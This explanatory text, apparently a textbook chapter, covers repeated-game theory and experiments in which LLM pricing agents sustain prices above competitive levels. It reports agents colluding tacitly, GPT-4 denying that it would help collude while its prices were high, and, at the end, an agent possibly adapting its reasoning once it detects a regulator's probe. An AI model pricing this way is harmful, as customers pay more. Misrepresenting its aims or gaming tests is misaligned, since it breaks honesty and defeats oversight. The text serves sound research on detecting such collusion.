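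The third step depends on learning. Two fixed players using the extortionate strategy above would eventually both defect and keep defecting, earning 1 each. But an agent that can adapt gains by cooperating more with an extortioner, and if both agents adapt, each pushes the other towards cooperation. In ShapeLLM's prisoner's dilemma, only one agent could shape its opponent, and it exploited that opponent.

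This may also explain why identifying the opponent was harmful. An agent that knows it faces another learner has no need to adapt during the match, so the other agent cannot extort it, and both can settle into defection. But language models told that their opponent was similar to them often cooperated more, so knowing who the opponent is can either increase or reduce cooperation, depending on how an agent was trained and what it is told.

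For the comparison with learners trained only against each other, Weis and colleagues removed both the random opponents and the preliminary training on random strategies, so either change could have contributed to the defection. The comparison in which agents knew their opponent is better evidence for the role of inference.

Weis and colleagues suggest that large models may learn to cooperate by the same route, since they already learn from context and train on varied material. But training on varied text differs from playing against varied opponents who affect the model's rewards, and the experiments cover only one game. Small networks treated the fixed length of 100 rounds as practically endless, but a more capable agent could learn to count the rounds, and cooperation could then unravel from the last round backward.

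## Applying the model to pricing and output decisions

Two firms that sell competing products and reset their prices every week are playing a repeated game. The firms are the players, prices or quantities are the actions, weekly profits are the payoffs, and past prices are the history. Each firm has many possible actions instead of two, and "cooperation" means keeping prices above the competitive level.

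### How patient the firms have to be

Three profits determine whether two firms can sustain high prices by the logic of GRIM. Let C be what each earns when they maximise their joint profit, and D the most one firm can earn in a single round by deviating alone. Let N be what each earns in the Nash equilibrium of the single round, to which both return for ever after a deviation. Deviating doesn't pay if C ≥ (1 − δ)D + δN, which rearranges to

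δ ≥ (D − C)/(D − N).

For the prisoner's dilemma this gives (5 − 3)/(5 − 1), the familiar 1/2.

In Bertrand competition, firms compete on price. Suppose the products are identical and every customer buys from the cheaper firm. If a monopolist would earn 100, two firms that both charge the monopoly price earn 50 each. A firm that charges a cent less earns almost 100, but afterwards competition pushes the price down to cost and profits to zero. The threshold is (100 − 50)/(100 − 0) = 1/2.

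In Cournot competition, firms choose quantities and the price depends on their total output. Suppose a firm that makes x units earns x(15 − X), where X is the total. The best reply to a rival's output y is (15 − y)/2, so in the Nash equilibrium each firm makes 5 units and earns 25. Joint profit is highest when each makes 3.75 and earns 28.125. The best reply to 3.75 is 5.625, which earns about 31.64. The threshold discount factor is therefore (31.64 − 28.125)/(31.64 − 25), or 9/17 (about 0.53). Replacing 15 with another number multiplies all three profits by the same factor, so 9/17 holds for any two firms facing linear demand with equal, constant unit costs.

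The Nash benchmark is less competitive here than in the first market. *Institutional AI* (2026) notes that this benchmark typically lies between perfect competition and monopoly. The firms would produce 15 units in total if they ignored their own effect on the price, 10 in the Nash equilibrium, and 7.5 if they maximised their joint profit.

Collusion requires more patience as the number of firms grows, because each firm gets a smaller share of the joint profit. With n firms, the minimum discount factor is 1 − 1/n when firms set prices and (n + 1)²/((n + 1)² + 4n) when they set quantities. For five firms, these are 0.8 and 0.64. But a firm that resets its prices daily and expects to be in business next year has a discount factor very close to 1. In a stable market with a few firms and visible prices, patience is therefore seldom the obstacle, and the outcome depends on the strategies the pricing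 agents follow.

### GPT-4 as a pricing agent

In the best-known experiment on this, from *Algorithmic Collusion by Large Language Models* (Fish, Gonczarowski and Shorrer, 2024), two GPT-4 agents set prices for 300 rounds. Their products differ, so a firm that charges more than its rival loses only some of its customers. Each agent's prompt includes its unit cost, a price ceiling, and the last 100 rounds of both firms' prices and its own sales and profits. It also includes the plans and insights the agent wrote in the previous round. The agents don't know the demand function or that their rival is a language model, and they can communicate only through prices.

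The Nash price in this market is 1.47, at which each firm earns 22.3. A monopolist that owned both firms would charge 1.92, and each firm would earn 33.75. If one firm charges the monopoly price, its rival's best one-round deviation is to cut its own price to about 1.66, which earns it about 41.2. GRIM could therefore sustain the monopoly price at any δ above about 0.39.

Fish and colleagues compared two prompts, P1 and P2. Both make long-run profit the top priority and encourage the agent to explore. P1 adds "you should not take actions which undermine profitability". P2 instead mentions risky or aggressive options and adds that "pricing lower than your competitor will typically lead to more product sold". They ran each prompt 21 times and averaged the results over the last 50 rounds.

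Both prompts led to prices above the Nash level. P2 agents averaged 1.69, almost halfway from the Nash price to the monopoly price. P1 agents charged substantially more, sometimes above the monopoly price, and their total profits came close to the monopoly level. The extra information in P2 can't explain the difference, because P1 agents also answered correctly when asked whether lower prices increase sales.

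When a P1 agent faced a P2 agent, the P2 agent charged less and earned more. This doesn't yet show that users in the prompt game would abandon P1. That depends on whether P2 earns more against P1 than a second P1 agent would, but the reported result only compares the profits of the two firms in the same market.

A third prompt told agents that "profit received sooner is always preferred to profit received later". Their average price was 1.685, almost the same as under P2. Fish and colleagues had expected that discounting might lower prices, as it would for perfectly rational agents. But the prompt's statement is true for any discount factor δ below 1, and in theory discounting changes behavior at the monopoly price only when δ falls below 0.39. A stated stopping probability of 0.7, equivalent to a δ of 0.3, would have been a stricter test.

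### Evidence that fear of a price war keeps prices up

The agents' written plans may help explain the high prices. Of the 239 sentences that mentioned a price war, 221 were closer in meaning to avoiding one than to starting one, and about 60% of those came from P1 agents. To test whether such sentences affect prices, Fish and colleagues rewound finished runs to one of rounds 2 to 13. They replaced an agent's plans with a sentence about avoiding a price war, erased its insights, and let it choose again.

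Over 3,024 such trials, the new prices were 0.039 higher on average than the originals. The increase was 0.058 for P2 agents and 0.020 for P1 agents, which may already have been avoiding price wars without writing about it. Sentences about undercutting the rival lowered prices by 0.038. Both experiments erased the insights, but prices moved in opposite directions, so the erasure can't explain both results.

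The content of the plans affects prices modestly. P2 prices were 0.22 above the Nash level, about four times the effect of the inserted sentence. Price-war sentences were also rare, at 239 out of more than 88,000. Price-war concerns in the plans therefore contribute to high prices in these runs, but they are probably not the only cause.

### Newer models and other deployments

Fish and colleagues repeated the P1 experiment in February 2026 with GPT-5.2 at high reasoning effort. The average price was 1.79, still well above the Nash level. *Mitigating Emergent Collusion in LLM Pricing Agents* (Garra, 2026) used both original prompts with DeepSeek-V3.1. P1 again led to higher prices than P2, but the high prices carried over less well. Prices under P1 exceeded the Nash price in only 76% of runs, and the average under P2 was below it.

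Lee and Park (2026), in *Faithful yet Collusive*, wrote their own prompts and tested nine models in the same kind of market. They scored profits so that 0 is the Nash level and 1 is the joint maximum. With two firms, Claude Sonnet 4.5 scored 0.98, GPT-5 scored 0.56 and Claude Haiku 4.5 scored 0.37. With three firms, the scores fell to 0.36, 0.27 and 0.19, though results varied so much between runs that the ranking is uncertain. Five of the six open-weight models scored below zero with two firms. Lee and Park describe these results as destructive competition, but prices far above the monopoly level can also push profits that low, so a low score doesn't show that customers paid less.

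In *On the Fragility of AI Agent Collusion*, Keppo, Li and colleagues (2026) varied the conditions that matter in repeated-game theory. Their agents used DeepSeek-R1, and the prompts set the time horizon over which each agent should maximise profit.

| Agents in the market | Price above the competitive level |
|---|---|
| Two patient agents | 22% |
| Two short-sighted agents | about 0% |
| One patient, one short-sighted | 10% |
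| Two patient agents, one with less market data | 7% |
| Three patient agents | 36% |
| Four patient agents | 11% |
| Five patient agents | 3% |
| Two patient agents, one on a smaller model | 21% |

Most of this fits the theory, but the rise from two agents to three doesn't. An explicit horizon changed prices, while the vague sentence about sooner and later profits did not. Running the firms on different-sized models made little difference to the final price, and *Who Leads and Who Collects* (2026) likewise reports that mixing models doesn't reliably disrupt collusion.

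How a firm deploys the model can matter as much as the model itself. In *How language model agents reshape price competition*, Bichler, Hierhager and colleagues (2026) put agents like those of Fish and colleagues in a market with identical products, where firms have a strong incentive to undercut each other. Prices stayed high, and customers kept only 15% of the total surplus. Customers kept 95% when the agents saw summaries of their own results, without the rival's prices, and chose a probability distribution over prices every 25 or 50 rounds. In a market with differentiated products, either hiding the rival's price or summarising the history roughly halved the price index. An agent that can't see a price cut has trouble punishing it, but Bichler and colleagues caution that the effect depends on the opponent. In one mixed market, an agent that couldn't see its rival's prices still learned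 from its own sales that high prices were profitable.

### A quantity game, round by round

Language models have also played Cournot games since at least 2024, when agents selling several products divided the market between them in *Strategic Collusion of LLM Agents*. *Competition and Cooperation of LLM Agents in Games* (Yao, Chen and Zhang, 2026) uses the single-product game worked out above, with Gemini Pro playing both firms.

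Both agents began at the Nash output of 5. Agent 1 cut its output to 4 in round two and then to 3.75. Agent 2 also cut its output to 4, and by round five both were producing 3.75, the output that maximises joint profit. Yao and colleagues then forced Agent 2 to produce 5.625, the most profitable one-round deviation, and Agent 1 responded by producing 5. When they cut Agent 2's output to 2.5, Agent 1 went back to 3.75.

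Whether that response would deter a real deviator depends on what ends the punishment. Deviating gains 3.52 in the first round. A single punishment round in which both firms produce 5 costs the deviator only 3.125, so deviating is profitable at every δ. Two such rounds would deter deviation when δ is at least 0.67. If Agent 1 keeps producing 5 until its rival has produced only 2.5 for a round, that round costs the rival about 9.4, which deters deviation when δ is at least 0.375. The experiment can't distinguish these cases, because the researchers never returned Agent 2 directly to 3.75.

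Cooperation weakened near the announced end of the game. One agent raised its output to 4.5 in round nine, and in the final round an agent produced 5.25, the best reply to 4.5. Under full backward induction, both agents would have produced 5 in every round.

It isn't clear how much of the cooperation came from the instructions. Yao and colleagues print their cooperative prompt only for a second game, in which agents bid for shares of a resource. In that prompt, they tell the agent that everyone gains from lower bids, and that it should signal with a low bid, match low bids and punish exploitation. When agents were told to maximise profit in the current round only, repeated play led to the Nash equilibrium.

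Yao and colleagues explain the agents' choices with a payoff that combines an agent's own profit, a weighted share of the other firm's profit, and a penalty for unequal outputs. They re-estimate the weight and the size of the penalty as play proceeds. Because both can be adjusted to fit each output, a good fit is weak evidence that fairness influences the agents' choices.

Yao and colleagues also found that when several agents saw only total output, the agents stopped cooperating and behaved erratically. They regard this as partly irrational, since the total is all an agent needs to calculate its profit. But with three or more firms, an agent can't tell from the total which firm to punish.

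### Forcing a price cut

High prices can come from a punishment strategy or from agents that fail to compete, and past prices are a poor guide to which is the cause. Fish and colleagues estimated that when the rival's last price was 1 lower, a P1 agent's next price was 0.10 lower and a P2 agent's was 0.02 lower, with the agent's own last price held constant. They interpret this as consistent with reward and punishment. However, Tran and Yu (2026), in *Is Anyone Enforcing the Cartel?*, calculate that a firm maximising only its current profit would lower its price by 0.29 to 0.44 of a rival's cut, because the cut also lowers the firm's own best price. Both of Fish and colleagues' estimates are below that range. In Garra's replication, the response was larger under P2, the prompt with the lower prices.

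A better test is to force a deviation, as earlier work did with simpler pricing algorithms. Tran and Yu's version has four steps:

1. Copy a running market, including every agent's history and notes.
2. In one copy, replace one firm's price with a lower one for a single round.
3. Let both copies continue with the same random seeds, and compare the rival's prices.
4. Add up the deviating firm's discounted profits in each copy to see whether the cut paid.

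Suppose both firms in Fish and colleagues' market charge 1.81 and earn 32.8 each. One firm cuts its price to 1.63 for one round, earns 36.7, and then returns to 1.81. The table compares three one-round replies, with δ = 0.95.

| Rival's price in the next round | Deviator's loss in that round | Total gain from the cut |
|---|---|---|
| 1.81 (no reaction) | 0 | 3.9 |
| 1.75 (follows 35% of the cut) | 3.4 | 0.7 |
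| 1.63 (matches the cut) | 9.8 | −5.4 |

Only the third reply deters the price cut. The second is a visible price reduction, but no larger than ordinary profit-seeking would produce, and the deviator still gains overall.

Tran and Yu trained small Qwen models by reinforcement learning, some against a rival that copied their last price and others against a rival that kept cheating. When paired with copies of themselves, both kinds charged prices slightly above the monopoly level and earned the same profits, so an observer could not have told the two markets apart by prices and profits alone. But when one agent was forced to cut its price, agents trained against the copying rival did not respond, so the cut was profitable. Agents trained against the cheating rival matched the cut in four of nine training runs, which made it unprofitable.

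Of nine pricing agents that were prompted without any such training, only GPT-5.2 with the prompt of Fish and colleagues punished price cuts. It matched them almost exactly, lowering its price by 1.01 for each unit cut. Only two of its eight sessions reached cartel-like prices, and the data don't show clearly whether cutting prices against it lost money. In other cases, the high prices seemed to come from a tendency to choose particular numbers. Qwen3-8B's price index fell from 1.86 to 0.98 when the currency unit changed tenfold, even though this change leaves every equilibrium the same. Cutting prices against Qwen3-8B was profitable.

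A forced price cut shows only how rivals respond to a cut of that size. The agents that had learned to match cuts deterred a 20% cut, but a rival could still gain from cuts of up to 5%. Both halves of the test are also necessary. In *Convergence to collusion in algorithmic pricing* (2026), which studies simpler learning algorithms, some punishment occurred in about a fifth of the simulations in which deviating was profitable. *AI agents in Algorithmic Electricity Markets* (2026) found clear retaliation in some simulated markets and none in another.

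Agents sometimes undercut a rival on their own, which shows whether the rival retaliates without an experimenter forcing a price cut. In one market run by Bichler and colleagues, an agent held the highest allowed price for the last 100 rounds while its rival undercut it by the smallest possible step in a third of those rounds. The undercutting agent earned 66% of the profits and met no retaliation. Prices were close to the monopoly level even though nothing deterred the undercutting.

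### Whether high prices amount to collusion

Researchers disagree about what to call these results. Fish and colleagues use "algorithmic collusion" whenever learning algorithms reach prices above the competitive level without people designing them to. Tran and Yu reserve "collusion" for cases where punishment makes deviating unprofitable. Keppo and colleagues argue that high prices harm customers whatever process produces them, and that the process inside a language model can't be observed. Bichler and colleagues avoid the word because of its legal meaning.

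The broad definition is adequate for measuring harm, but the narrower one is more useful for predicting whether high prices will last. If agents don't punish price cuts, a firm can raise its profit by switching to an agent that undercuts, so competition may eventually bring prices down. If agents do punish cuts, the same switch loses money and the high prices can last.

A regulator can learn little from the prompt. P1 contains nothing about rivals or retaliation, and the same model with a similar aim can price competitively or not depending on the history it is given. Asking the model doesn't help either, since GPT-4 responded to Fish and colleagues that it wouldn't help anyone collude. In Garra's experiments, a warning in the prompt cut the P1 price index from 0.57 to 0.24. Deducting a charge for persistent overpricing from the agents' profits lowered it to 0.08, although each condition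 had only seven runs.

Reasoning logs can give a regulator leads on collusion, but they can't rule it out. Lee and Park found that cooperative aims appeared openly in the Claude models' reasoning when they priced high, so those logs would give a regulator a lead. GPT-5's reasoning included the factors that its prices responded to, but it still charged more than the Nash price. Tran and Yu report the opposite problem, that most agents that write about price wars never wage one.

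Market data can show that prices are too high if the regulator knows costs and demand, but they seldom show why. To find out, the regulator needs to be able to copy and perturb the deployed system, including its memory, its format for past prices and its update schedule. *Collusion Risks Among AI Reasoning Agents Justify Certification Requirements* (2026) proposes certifying agents before they make market decisions, and such an examination could naturally include forced price cuts of different sizes. Lee and Park point out that an agent may undermine any test of this kind by adapting its reasoning once it detects the probe.
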